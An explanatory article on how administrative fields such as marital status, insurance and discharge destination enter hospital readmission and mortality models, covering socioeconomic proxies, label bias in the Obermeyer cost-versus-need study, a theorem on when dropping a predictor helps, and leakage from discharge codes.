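# Administrative variables in health risk models: telling useful signal from proxies for socioeconomic status

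## What administrative variables are and why risk models use them

A risk model is a statistical or machine-learning model that estimates a patient's chance of a future event. In hospital care, the event is usually death, a long stay, or readmission, which most often means a return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. Staff use the estimates to decide which patients get extra attention, such as a follow-up call or home visit. Part of the motive is financial. *Assessing the impact of social determinants of health on predictive models* puts the cost of readmissions under Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, at over $26 billion a year, and hospitals with excess readmission rates face payment cuts.

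Many of the inputs to these models are clinical, such as diagnoses, blood results and vital signs. The rest are administrative variables, which staff record to register, bill, place or discharge a patient rather than to describe the illness. Marital status, for example, predicts readmission even though it is not a symptom. A plan to send the patient to a nursing home also predicts readmission, partly because a nurse or social worker has already judged that the patient would struggle at home. Such variables can raise a model's measured accuracy for good or bad reasons, and the accuracy figure alone is not enough to tell which.

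### How developers build and judge a risk model

Developers first choose a label, the recorded outcome they train the model to predict. Label bias occurs when the label differs systematically from the outcome that matters, for example when cost is used in place of need. Developers also choose when the model will make its prediction. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) predicts at admission whether a patient will die in the hospital, and at discharge whether the patient will be readmitted, using only events available by that time. Its data come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of de-identified records from a Boston hospital. Any variable the model uses as input is a predictor.

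Training a risk model means adjusting the weight on each predictor until the estimated risks closely fit the known outcomes of past admissions. A flexible model can memorise its training cases, so developers keep some cases out of training. *Knowledge-Enriched Structured EHR Features for 30-Day Hospital Readmission Prediction on MIMIC-IV* (2026) divides 422,622 admissions into 60% for training, 20% for validation (choosing between versions of the model) and 20% for the final test. All of a patient's admissions stay in the same part, so the model cannot score well by recognising patients from its training data. The records also reflect the hospital's usual practices. For example, if staff routinely sent frail patients without family to a nursing facility, the data reflect that practice as well as the patients' frailty.

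Tests of these models mostly use two measures. One is AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the event than to a random patient who does not. Papers on yes-or-no outcomes also call it the C statistic. For example, a model might predict risks of 40% and 15% for two patients who later return to hospital, and 30%, 10% and 5% for three who do not. Of the six possible pairs of a returning and a non-returning patient, the returning patient has the higher predicted risk in five. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

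A model is well calibrated when its predicted risks match observed rates, overall or within a group. If 200 patients each have a predicted risk of 20% and 40 of them return, the model is well calibrated for those 200. Suppose half of them are married and half widowed, and 14 of the married and 26 of the widowed patients return. The prediction is right on average, but too high for the married patients and too low for the widowed ones. Adding marital status to the model would correct this, which is one legitimate reason for using the field.

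AUC does not detect errors of this kind when they leave the ranking of patients unchanged. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every predicted risk by 100 would not change the AUC, although no patient would then appear to be at high risk. They also reject any AUC threshold for calling a model useful, because AUC does not account for the harm done by a false alarm or a missed case. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record Embedded Readmissions Clinical Decision Support Tool* followed a readmission model in routine use at three hospitals in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was between 0.716 and 0.760, and between 22% and 25% of the patients it flagged were readmitted.

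### Who records the fields, and for what

Practice varies between hospitals, but the usual arrangement is as follows.

| Field | Who usually records it, and when | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Registration staff, at admission | Registration |
| Insurance | Registration or billing staff, at admission | Payment |
| Postcode | Registration staff, at admission | Contact and billing |
| Language | Registration staff, at admission | Communication, including interpreters |
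| Admission source | Registration staff, at admission | Tracking patients; billing |
| Discharge destination | Ward and billing staff, at or after discharge | Placement and payment |
| Case-management notes | Nurses and social workers, during the stay | Arranging care after discharge |

In MIMIC, most of these fields are in one table, which comes from the hospital's admission, discharge and transfer system. Staff record insurance, language and marital status again for each admission, so the values can change between stays.

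The definitions are narrower than a modeller might assume. The NHS Data Dictionary's *PERSON MARITAL STATUS* defines the field as legal marital status, with separate codes for "not disclosed" and "not known". Someone who has lived with a partner for twenty years may therefore be recorded as "single". Arkansas hospital data record marital status as of the date of admission, and ACHI's *HSP012*, the dictionary entry for that field, gives its coverage as 90%.

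Discharge planning leaves several traces, including clinical paperwork. The US federal regulation *42 CFR § 482.43* (2020) requires hospitals to identify, early in the stay, patients likely to suffer harm after discharge without a proper plan. A registered nurse, social worker or other qualified person must develop or supervise a discharge planning evaluation, which covers the patient's likely need for services such as home health care or hospice, and whether the patient can get them. The evaluation goes into the medical record, and staff must update the plan as the patient's condition changes.

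The other trace is the discharge status code, a two-digit billing code for where the patient is when the encounter ends. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, can pay a hospital less when the patient moves to another facility than when the patient goes home. CMS's *Clarification of Patient Discharge Status Codes and Hospital Transfer Policies* (2015) followed inspections that found hospitals had coded patients as discharged home after transferring them to further care. The training data for a model that uses this code would include such billing errors.

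### How they get into models

Administrative variables often enter a model without anyone choosing them individually, because they are already in the table that the developer passes to the software. *MedFeat* (2026), a study of automated feature engineering, lists admission location, insurance, language and marital status among its inputs for predicting both death in intensive care and readmission. *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction* (2026) includes insurance and admission source among its 26 predictors, but leaves out creatinine and haemoglobin because the data extract did not contain them. One hospital dataset, which LKS-CHART's *Baseline Values* documents, includes the patient's religion in its training, validation and test files.

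Other teams add social information on purpose. *Social and behavioral determinants of health in the era of artificial intelligence* (Bompelli, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 79 studies that drew such information from health records. Of these, 56 used it to predict outcomes, and seven looked at marital status. *Using social risks to predict unplanned hospital readmission and emergency care* grouped diagnoses, screenings and procedure codes from 156,690 admissions of US veterans into nine kinds of social risk. After adjustment for age, sex and a medical risk score, the probability of readmission was 9.1% for patients with food insecurity and 5.2% for those with no recorded social risk. Food insecurity indicates a need more directly than marital status does, and a hospital can act on it.

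Free text is a third way for administrative variables to enter a model. Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Prediction of Readmission in Geriatric Patients From Clinical Notes*, mined notes for psychosocial topics and added them to an existing readmission index. The AUC rose by 8.46% for geriatric patients, and more of the useful material came from social workers and case managers than from physicians. Language models can process whole notes without anyone specifying variables, so they can still use a mention of the patient's late husband after the marital-status column is removed. Timing also matters, because a discharge summary describes the whole stay. *DeVisE* (2025), a test of language models that predict death and length of stay, limits each summary to what was known at admission.

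### A published example

*Predicting all-cause readmissions using electronic health record data from the entire hospitalization* (2016) describes a model simple enough to take apart. Its developers used 32,922 admissions to six hospitals in north Texas, of which 12.7% led to an unplanned readmission within 30 days. They built the model on half of the admissions and tested it on the other half. Among the candidates were marital status, which they entered as a "proxy for social isolation", and measures of poverty, unemployment, income and education for the patient's zip code. A stepwise procedure then discarded candidates that added too little. Of the 24 predictors left, seven are administrative:

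| Predictor | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio in the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicaid insurance | 1.97 | 1.55 |
| Widowed | 1.44 | 1.27 |
| Emergency visits in past year, per visit | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| Hospital stays in past year, per stay | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| Unplanned (nonelective) admission | 1.75 | 1.42 |
| Length of stay, per day | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Discharge to hospice | 0.51 | 0.23 |

Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. An odds ratio of 1.27 means that a widowed patient has 27% higher odds of readmission than a patient who is not widowed but has the same values on the other 23 predictors. None of the zip-code measures stayed in the model.

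The model's AUC was 0.69 on the test half. A version using only first-day data had reached 0.67, so the clinical and administrative data from the rest of the stay together added 0.02. The model was well calibrated, though it slightly overestimated in the lowest and highest fifths of risk. Average predicted risk ranged from 4.1% in the lowest tenth of patients to 36.5% in the highest.

### Five reasons a variable may predict

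A variable can predict an outcome because it affects the outcome, shares a cause with it, is a proxy for socioeconomic status, records a clinical decision, or contains the outcome. Several of these can be true of the same variable.

Some administrative variables may predict an outcome because they affect it. A spouse may notice that a patient is getting worse, collect prescriptions and drive to the clinic, so losing a spouse could itself raise the risk. This is the reasoning behind treating marital status as a sign of isolation. Discharge planning is also meant to affect outcomes, and the federal rule lists reducing preventable readmissions among its aims. The benefit is hard to see in ordinary records because the patients who get the most elaborate plans are the ones staff worry about. *Impact of Social Risk Screening on Discharge Care Processes and Postdischarge Outcomes* found that patients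 discharged home with home health services, or to other care settings, had higher odds of readmission than those who went home without those services. The home health services are unlikely to have caused this difference.

**The variable shares a cause with the outcome.** Old age makes people more likely to be widowed and more likely to fall ill again. In the half of the Texas data used to build the model, 17.2% of widowed patients were readmitted, against 12.0% of married ones. Age and illness explain part of that gap, which is why the odds ratio for widowhood falls from 1.44 to 1.27 when the other predictors are included. The rest may be an effect of widowhood or of frailty that the model does not measure. For discharge destination, the shared cause is usually frailty. Of the Texas patients who went to nursing or long-term care facilities, 18.0% were readmitted, against 11.9% of those who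 went home. Discharge to these facilities is not among the final 24 predictors, most likely because the clinical measures already contained most of the same information.

**Some administrative variables stand in for socioeconomic status (SES).** SES is a person's position in income, education, occupation and wealth, which researchers often approximate with data on the area where the person lives. A proxy is a variable that predicts an outcome because it is correlated with something else that is not in the model. Marital status can be a proxy for SES because a second adult often means a second income. Discharge destination can be one because getting a place in a good facility depends on insurance and money as well as need. The Texas figures show why this should not be assumed too quickly, even for insurance. Medicaid patients had a readmission rate of 22.1%, but patients who were on charity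 care, paying for themselves or in the "other" category had a rate of 10.1%, slightly below the 11.0% of privately insured patients. If insurance simply ranked people by poverty, the charity and self-pay group should not have the lowest rate. Medicaid also covers many people with disabilities, and uninsured patients may avoid returning to the hospital because they fear the bill.

**It records a clinical decision.** Predictive information that comes from what staff did or planned, and not from the patient's measured condition, is a care-process signal. Hospice is the clearest case in the Texas model. These patients are very ill, but they and their doctors have usually decided against further hospital treatment, so they seldom return; once the model accounts for how ill they are, the odds ratio drops from 0.51 to 0.23. (The developers left out patients who died outside hospital within 30 days,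 so early deaths do not explain the figure. A hospital using the model at discharge cannot make the same exclusion.)

Models can predict outcomes fairly well from this kind of signal. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions using demographic and provider details and first-day charges, but no test results. The charges are useful because they reflect what doctors ordered, which is evidence of what they suspected. The models reached an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital and 0.71 for readmission. Published models with full clinical records had reached 0.95 and 0.77, but on data from only two hospitals, so the comparison is rough.

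Notes have the same property. *Augmenting the Hospital Score with social risk factors to improve prediction*, a study of patients after a heart attack, found mentions of practical support in the notes of 51.3% of readmitted patients and 32.2% of the others. Staff write about support at home when they think a patient will need it, and the support itself probably does no harm. Marital status fits this explanation less well because no clinician decides it, but it can still influence a decision, as when a patient with a spouse goes home and a similar patient living alone goes to a facility. An "unknown" entry may mean that the patient arrived too ill to answer.

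**The variable contains the outcome.** Leakage is the use of information that would not exist, or would already contain the answer, when the model is used. One of the values of discharge location in MIMIC is "DIED", so a model that uses this field to predict hospital death already has the answer. Leakage is subtler in readmission models, where the billing codes include a parallel set for patients whose readmission the hospital has already planned. Hospitals also revise codes after discharge. In an example from CMS, a patient goes home, sees a doctor and enters a second hospital the same day, and the first hospital will probably have to change its code from "home" to "transfer". The corrected record reflects an event that nobody knew about at discharge. Marital status rarely leaks, but it can if a developer carelessly fills a blank entry with the value from the patient's next admission, because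 the filled blank reveals that there was a next admission.

### Confounding, prediction and decisions

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated even if neither affects the other, so the term applies only to causal questions. If the question is whether widowhood raises the risk of readmission, age is a confounder, and the analyst has to adjust for it. A model that only predicts who will be readmitted doesn't estimate the effect of widowhood, so age and widowhood are both predictors, judged by whether they improve its predictions. For this reason, Ramspek, Steyerberg and colleagues (2021) argue in *Prediction or causality?* that the concept does not belong in studies of pure prediction. People who discuss risk models often call any suspicious predictor a confounder, so when someone objects that marital status is "confounded" in a predictive model, it helps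 to ask which of the five reasons they have in mind.

Researchers often confuse prediction with causation. Ramspek and colleagues examined 180 observational studies from leading medical journals and found that 14 of the 47 prediction studies interpreted their predictors as causes. One was a dementia risk score that included marital status and body mass index; its developers described a high body mass index as partly protective. Romo, Barcellini and colleagues (2025), in *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature*, found that 32 of 40 papers on drug-resistant tuberculosis conflated the two to some degree. The same caution applies to counterfactual edits, in which researchers change one detail of a patient's record and compare the model's outputs before and after. Changing "widowed" to "married" shows how much the model relies on that field, not what would have happened to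 the patient had the spouse lived.

A hospital forecasting how many beds it will need next month can use non-causal predictors as long as the patterns hold. Using a score to allocate care raises two further problems. The patients at highest risk are not necessarily those whom an intervention would help most, and a score built on past care can repeat the faults of that care. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients. It reserves the treatment for those with the longest predicted survival, using a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. This denies radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, which respond better to it. These patients die sooner, as predicted, and the model's AUC stays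 high or even rises.

Using an administrative variable such as marital status in a risk model can perpetuate the poor outcomes it predicts. Suppose widowed patients have done badly after discharge because nobody arranged help at home, and a model correctly predicts this. If a hospital uses the score to send help, these patients may well do better, and the model will then appear less accurate. If the hospital instead uses the score to give rehabilitation places to patients with better prospects, widowed patients will continue to do badly and the model will still appear accurate.

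## Checking the predicted outcome before judging the predictors

An audit of a risk model should start with the label, the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, because every measure of a predictor's usefulness depends on it. When adding marital status or insurance raises a model's AUC, the field has helped predict that recorded outcome. If the recorded outcome differs systematically from the one the hospital cares about, the field may only be helping to predict the difference.

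Many labels in hospital data carry this risk because they count care that patients received. A readmission requires a patient to get back to a hospital and a doctor to admit them. If someone gets worse at home but stays there because they fear the bill or have nobody around to call an ambulance, they are recorded in the training data as a good outcome. Length of stay, which some models predict partly from postcodes, includes days when a patient is well enough to leave but has no nursing-home place. Cost depends on both how ill a patient was and what care they could get.

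The auditor begins by writing down what the hospital wants to know and what the label records. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024), a set of consensus recommendations, calls for dataset documentation to state who chose each label and how they generated it, and to flag labels at high risk of bias. One of its examples is using health-care cost to estimate health-care need.

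### An algorithm that predicted cost in place of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the US each year.

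Outsiders rarely have access to the details of a commercial algorithm, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, the outcome it was trained to predict and the patients' later records, so they could look for the cause of any bias as well as measure its size. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year. It did not use race. The health system automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

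The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, all of them insured. The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often a person sees a doctor, but test results showed the same pattern. At any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

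The algorithm's cost predictions, however, were well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who checked calibration by race using only cost as the outcome would have found almost nothing wrong.

Both findings hold because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, because of transport, work and childcare. They also suggest that race can affect care directly, through discrimination or patients' distrust of doctors. Whatever the combination of causes, an accurate prediction of cost will understate the needs of Black patients.

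To estimate the gap's effect on selection, the researchers simulated a version without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then tested the label by training three new models the same way, again without race, each to predict a different outcome. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest, in data kept out of training.

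| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group then accounted for 12.1% of costs instead of 16.5%, which matters only if the programme aims to find expensive patients. This was one of its aims, so the manufacturer had some reason to predict cost. However, the evidence on these programmes suggests that they work mainly by preventing acute crises, and that they increase some other spending, such as on primary care.

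Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the health system had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without changing the sample, predictors or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

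Later researchers have looked for ways to catch such a problem before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used AEquity, a metric based on how readily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, AEquity differed between Black and White patients by 0.47 when the label was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the label was active chronic conditions. Differences remained among lower-risk patients, so a label that works well for high-risk patients may not work as well for others.

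In a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, Obermeyer warned that careless use of medical records and insurance claims would "teach algorithms bad lessons". In *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), a podcast episode from the US health policy organisation KFF, he discussed how far the industry has come since his study.

### A worked example with cost and need

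A biased label also changes which predictors are worth having. Suppose that each patient has a current level of need, N0, and a level of barriers to getting care, Z, such as living far from a clinic. The two are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above average. Barriers reduce spending at any level of need:

- Past cost: X = N0 − 0.5Z + noise with variance 0.25
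- Next year's need: N1 = 0.8N0 + noise with variance 0.36
- Next year's cost: C1 = N1 − 0.5Z

The hospital wants to find the patients with the greatest need next year, but it only has records of cost, so it trains its model to predict C1. The best prediction is 0.64X − 0.18Z using past cost and barriers, or 0.70X using past cost alone. The table gives the mean squared error of each model, where lower is better, and includes two more models that the hospital could train if it had records of need.

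| Model predicts | Tested on | Error with Z | Error without Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Cost | 0.488 | 0.515 |
| Cost | Need | 0.738 | 0.615 |
| Need | Need | 0.488 | 0.573 |

A developer who has only cost records can see only the first row, so they keep Z. But keeping Z raises the error in predicting need by a fifth, as the second row shows.

Two patients with the same past cost (X = 1) illustrate the problem. One faces high barriers to care (Z = 1) and the other faces low ones (Z = −1). The first patient is probably sicker, having reached the same cost despite trouble getting care. The best estimate of next year's need, 0.64X + 0.32Z, is 0.96 for the first patient and 0.32 for the second. The cost model with Z reverses their order, predicting 0.46 and 0.82, because the barriers will also hold down the first patient's spending next year, and this effect (−0.5Z) outweighs the evidence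 of greater need (+0.32Z). The model without Z predicts 0.70 for both, which is too low for the first and too high for the second but does not rank the healthier patient first.

The last row of the table shows why an auditor should check the label before deleting any variable. When the model predicts need, removing information about barriers raises the error from 0.488 to 0.573. An auditor who saw Z lowering the scores of patients with poor access and deleted it without checking the label would improve the cost model. Switching to a better label would have helped much more and made Z worth keeping.

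### When leaving out a predictor improves the model

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves a general result about the common advice to give a model every available variable, on the grounds that useful ones will help and useless ones will do no harm. The advice is sound when the label is the true outcome, but it can fail when the label is biased.

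Let Y be the true outcome, L the label, X the predictors already in the model, and Z the predictor in question. Let A = E[L | X, Z] be the best prediction of the label with Z, and B = E[L | X] the best prediction without it. The theorem is:

E[(A − Y)²] − E[(B − Y)²] = E[Var(L | X)] − E[Var(L | X, Z)] − 2E[Cov(A, Y | X)]

The left side is the extra error that Z causes in predicting the true outcome. The first two terms on the right together equal how much Z improves prediction of the label, which is never negative. The last term depends on how A relates to the true outcome among patients with the same values of X. If A tends to be higher for patients whose true outcome is lower, the covariance is negative, the right side is positive, and the model is better without Z.

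Improving the prediction of the label counts against Z because the improvement also measures how far Z moves the predictions. These movements add error unless they follow the true outcome closely enough to make up for it.

Expanding the two squares on the left side of the theorem and cancelling E[Y²] leaves E[A²] − E[B²] − 2(E[AY] − E[BY]). Among patients with the same X, the average of A is B, so E[A²] − E[B²] is the average variance of A among such patients. This equals the drop in the label's unexplained variance when Z is added to the model. For the same reason, E[AY] − E[BY] is the average covariance of A and Y among such patients. Substituting these two results gives the theorem.

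In the worked example, Z improves the prediction of cost by 0.515 − 0.488 = 0.027, and the covariance term adds 0.096. The total is 0.123, which matches the difference between 0.738 and 0.615 in the table.

The corollary is easier to use. It applies when Z is a single variable that enters the prediction in a straight line, so that A = f(X) + cZ, and when Z changes the predictions at all. In that case the model predicts the true outcome better without Z if either of these conditions holds:

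- E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(L, Z | X)] have opposite signs
- E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] is zero

A developer should drop a predictor if, among patients who are alike on the other predictors, it is positively correlated with the label and negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse. The corollary follows from the theorem because c has the same sign as the covariance of Z with the label, and the covariance of A with Y is c times the covariance of Z with Y. In the example, given past cost, the covariance of barriers is −0.15 with next year's cost and +0.27 with next year's need.

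The phrase "given the other predictors" is essential because barriers and need are independent in the example, so a developer who looked at the two alone would find no correlation. They correlate only when patients with equal past costs are compared. Past cost depends on both barriers and need, so among these patients, those with higher barriers must have had greater need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the effect with policing. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. A model trained on arrests will still rate that person as higher risk.

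The second condition matters when a hospital has good clinical data. If the model in the example could use current need, past cost would add nothing to the prediction of future need. It would still improve the prediction of future cost, because a patient who spent less than expected probably faces barriers that will persist. By the corollary, a developer who trains the model to predict cost should then leave past cost out.

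Some label errors don't cause this problem, such as random typing mistakes in billing amounts. In the 2023 preprint of the paper, the same researchers prove that if the label equals the true outcome plus noise independent of all the predictors, adding a predictor never makes the model worse on average. But errors that are more common for patients who are poor, live alone or have a particular insurer can cause the problem, and administrative variables are often correlated with those errors.

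### A test on health data

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tried their idea on the care-management problem. They trained two models to predict future medical costs. The larger model used 150 predictors covering sex, race, age, current health and past spending, while the smaller one used only the 128 that covered current health. They then ranked patients by each model's predictions and counted how many of the top-ranked patients had high needs, defined as at least three chronic diseases in the following year.

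At every programme size tested, the smaller model selected more high-needs patients and more Black patients than the larger model did. The larger model tended to select people who were likely to spend a lot, and those people were disproportionately White.

This test used synthetic patient records, which Obermeyer's team generated to approximate the relationships among variables in the real records it could not release. The test also removed 22 predictors at once, so it cannot show how much of the harm came from past spending and how much from demographics. The test is still useful evidence that the effect can occur with a realistic set of health variables and with a measure of success other than squared error, the only measure the theorem covers.

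### What an auditor can do without the true outcome

The corollary is hard to apply mainly because it requires two signs, and hospital data usually provide only one. Anyone with the training data can calculate how a predictor relates to the label, given the other predictors. But if nobody recorded the true outcome, the predictor's relationship with it can't be calculated, even with more data on the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues describe several ways to proceed.

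A hospital that cannot measure the true outcome, need, in every patient may be able to measure it in a few hundred, for example by phoning or examining them a month after discharge. This would be too few patients to train a model but could be enough to compare two existing ones. In the worked example, the correlation between barriers and need is 0.39 after adjusting for past cost, and a sample of 100 patients would almost certainly reveal its sign. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 would require roughly 800 patients. The hospital has to choose the sample at random from everyone it discharged, because a sample of only those who came back for an appointment would miss the patients whose absence causes the bias.

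**Changing the label** is the most direct remedy when the records already contain a better outcome, and Obermeyer and colleagues argue that it makes special statistical corrections for race unnecessary. The new label needs the same scrutiny as the old one. For instance, a count of chronic conditions omits undiagnosed ones, so it probably still understates the needs of people who seldom see a doctor. For readmission models, a hospital might add deaths after discharge, or emergency visits that did not lead to admission. Deaths are especially useful because they do not depend on the patient reaching the hospital.

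**An auditor can test how much the answer depends on assumptions.** *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) recommends this for unmeasured influences such as health-care access. The auditor assumes a range of relationships between the label and the true outcome and checks which model would do better under each. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony arrests in a US county. They had data on later arrests but not on later offences, so they simulated offences under different assumptions about neighbourhood. The model without neighbourhood did better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with neighbourhood did better if they were sufficiently more likely to.

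The same method works on the cost example. The auditor can see in the data that the cost model subtracts 0.18Z, but cannot see that barriers reduce next year's cost by 0.5Z at a given level of need. Suppose the auditor replaces 0.5 with an unknown number, k, and recalculates the error on need for different values of k. The model without Z is better whenever k is above 0.09. (The corollary guarantees this only from 0.18 upwards, because its condition is sufficient but not necessary.) The auditor therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of k. Reasonable evidence that barriers reduce spending by more than about 0.1Z would be enough to show that the model without Z is better, and studies of access to care may well provide that evidence.

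If even that is impossible, the auditor can at least reason about the likely signs of the associations. For many readmission models, the outcome that matters is whether a patient gets worse after discharge. In the Texas data, patients who were on charity care or paying for their own care returned slightly less often than privately insured patients. If they stayed away because of the bill, these insurance categories could be negatively associated with readmission but positively associated with getting worse, and a model trained on readmission would rank such patients too low. However, those rates are unadjusted, and the corollary applies to patients who are alike on the other predictors. Discharge to hospice raises a similar problem, since hospice patients seldom return but are very ill.

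Widowhood looks different, because widowed patients in Texas were readmitted more often even after adjustment for the other predictors, and they are probably also more likely to get worse at home. If widowhood is positively associated with both outcomes, the corollary gives no reason to drop marital status. The readmission label may still understate the risk for widowed patients, because some of those who get worse have nobody to take them back to hospital.

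## Discharge planning: separating leakage from clinical judgment

Once the label is settled, the auditor traces each predictor to its origin. This is simple for marital status, because registration staff ask for it at admission. It is harder for discharge planning, because nurses, social workers and doctors produce the data throughout the stay, revise them as the patient's situation changes, and often write down what they expect to happen. Some of these data do not exist yet when the model makes its prediction. Others are available by then but record a conclusion staff have already reached.

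### Tracing one patient's planning data

Suppose that an 81-year-old woman who lives alone breaks her hip on a Monday. At 8 am on Wednesday, a model estimates whether she will stay for seven days or more. In the end she leaves on the Tuesday of the following week. Her record might include these items:

| Recorded | Item | Who created it, and why | Visible at 8 am Wednesday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 2 pm | Expected discharge date: Friday | Hospital software, from the usual stay after a hip repair | Yes |
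| Tuesday, 10 am | Walking test | Physiotherapist, for every hip patient | Yes |
| Tuesday, 3 pm | Case-manager referral | Nurse, worried about the stairs at home | Yes |
| Wednesday, 7:30 am | "Likely rehab, not home" | Surgeon, in a progress note | Only if the note is already saved |
| Wednesday, 11 am | Expected discharge date changed to next Tuesday | Case manager, after calling rehabilitation facilities | No |
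| Next Tuesday | Discharge summary and destination | Ward staff, to hand over care | No |
| The week after | Diagnosis and discharge status codes | Coder, for billing | No |

The auditor first fixes the moment of prediction. It should be a time that staff can identify for every patient without knowing the outcome, such as 8 am on the second day after admission. Some studies use "24 hours before discharge", but ward staff don't know when that is in advance, and training a model this way leaks information about the discharge date.

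The next step is to reconstruct what staff could see at that moment. Databases often keep only the latest value of a field. By the time a developer extracts this patient's data, her expected discharge date has become next Tuesday, which almost gives the model the answer. The developer needs the field's version history or has to leave the field out. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, also distinguish between when staff collect a measurement, when the result exists and when it becomes visible. These times can be hours apart, so a blood sample taken at 6 am may have no result at 8 am.

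Finally, the auditor asks who created each item and why. The walking test and the case-manager referral are both visible on Wednesday morning. The physiotherapist tests every hip patient, so the score mainly reflects how well this patient walks. The referral exists because a nurse was worried. If the hospital assigns case managers by risk score, the referral also reflects an earlier prediction. A field's name rarely shows why the item was created, so the auditor has to ask ward staff and check how often it appears. A referral that 95% of hip patients receive is close to routine, while one that 30% receive reflects a choice.

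Developers sometimes skip this last step because they consider a model safe once it uses nothing from the future. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) calls this the "no time machine" rule and argues that avoiding leakage takes more nuance.

### Leakage and three problems that pass a timing check

Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems that need different remedies. Their examples come mostly from sepsis and surgery, but the same categories fit discharge planning:

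| Problem | Example in discharge planning | Leakage? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later information enters an earlier prediction | Discharge codes; notes written after the prediction | Yes | Freeze the record as it stood at the moment of prediction |
| Staff judgment enters the predictors | Case-manager referral; "likely home tomorrow" | No | Trace where each item came from; test the model on predictions made before the judgment |
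| Staff judgment shapes the label | Length of stay, because staff decide when a patient leaves | No | State what the label means and who determines it |
| Care changes the outcome | Home visits that prevent some readmissions | No | Describe the prediction as a risk under usual care; study the effect of the visits separately |

Leakage is always an error, but the referral and the surgeon's phrase are care-process signals, and their value depends on what the hospital wants to use the model for. A manager who needs to know how many beds will be free tomorrow benefits from a model that uses the phrase "likely home tomorrow", since the surgeon is probably right. Even if its AUC is the same, the model is of little help to a team that wants to find patients whose planning should start early, because the phrase appears only after someone has started planning.

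Care-process signals also depend on local routine. A model trained on data from a hospital where case managers see worrying patients on the first day may lose much of its accuracy at a hospital where they see them on the third.

A model that predicts length of stay is partly predicting staff decisions and bed supply, whatever its predictors are. Removing the planning fields therefore leaves staff judgment in the label.

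### Codes from the end of the stay

Leakage is the easiest of these problems to prevent, but it is common in published work. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, reviewed studies that used the MIMIC databases. The MIMIC documentation makes clear that coders assign diagnosis codes by reading the signed notes after the patient has left. Even so, of 92 studies that predicted an event within a hospital stay, 37 (40.2%) used that stay's diagnosis codes as predictors. The reviewers picked the studies with the most citations per year, so the figure may not hold for the field as a whole.

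Ramadan and colleagues trained models on the codes alone, without vital signs, blood results or medications, to test how much information about the outcome the codes contain. The data covered 422,534 admissions, of which 2.0% ended in death. A simple logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976, better than published models that used the same database and many more predictors. The codes with the highest odds ratios included cardiac arrest (220), brain death (113) and palliative care (98).

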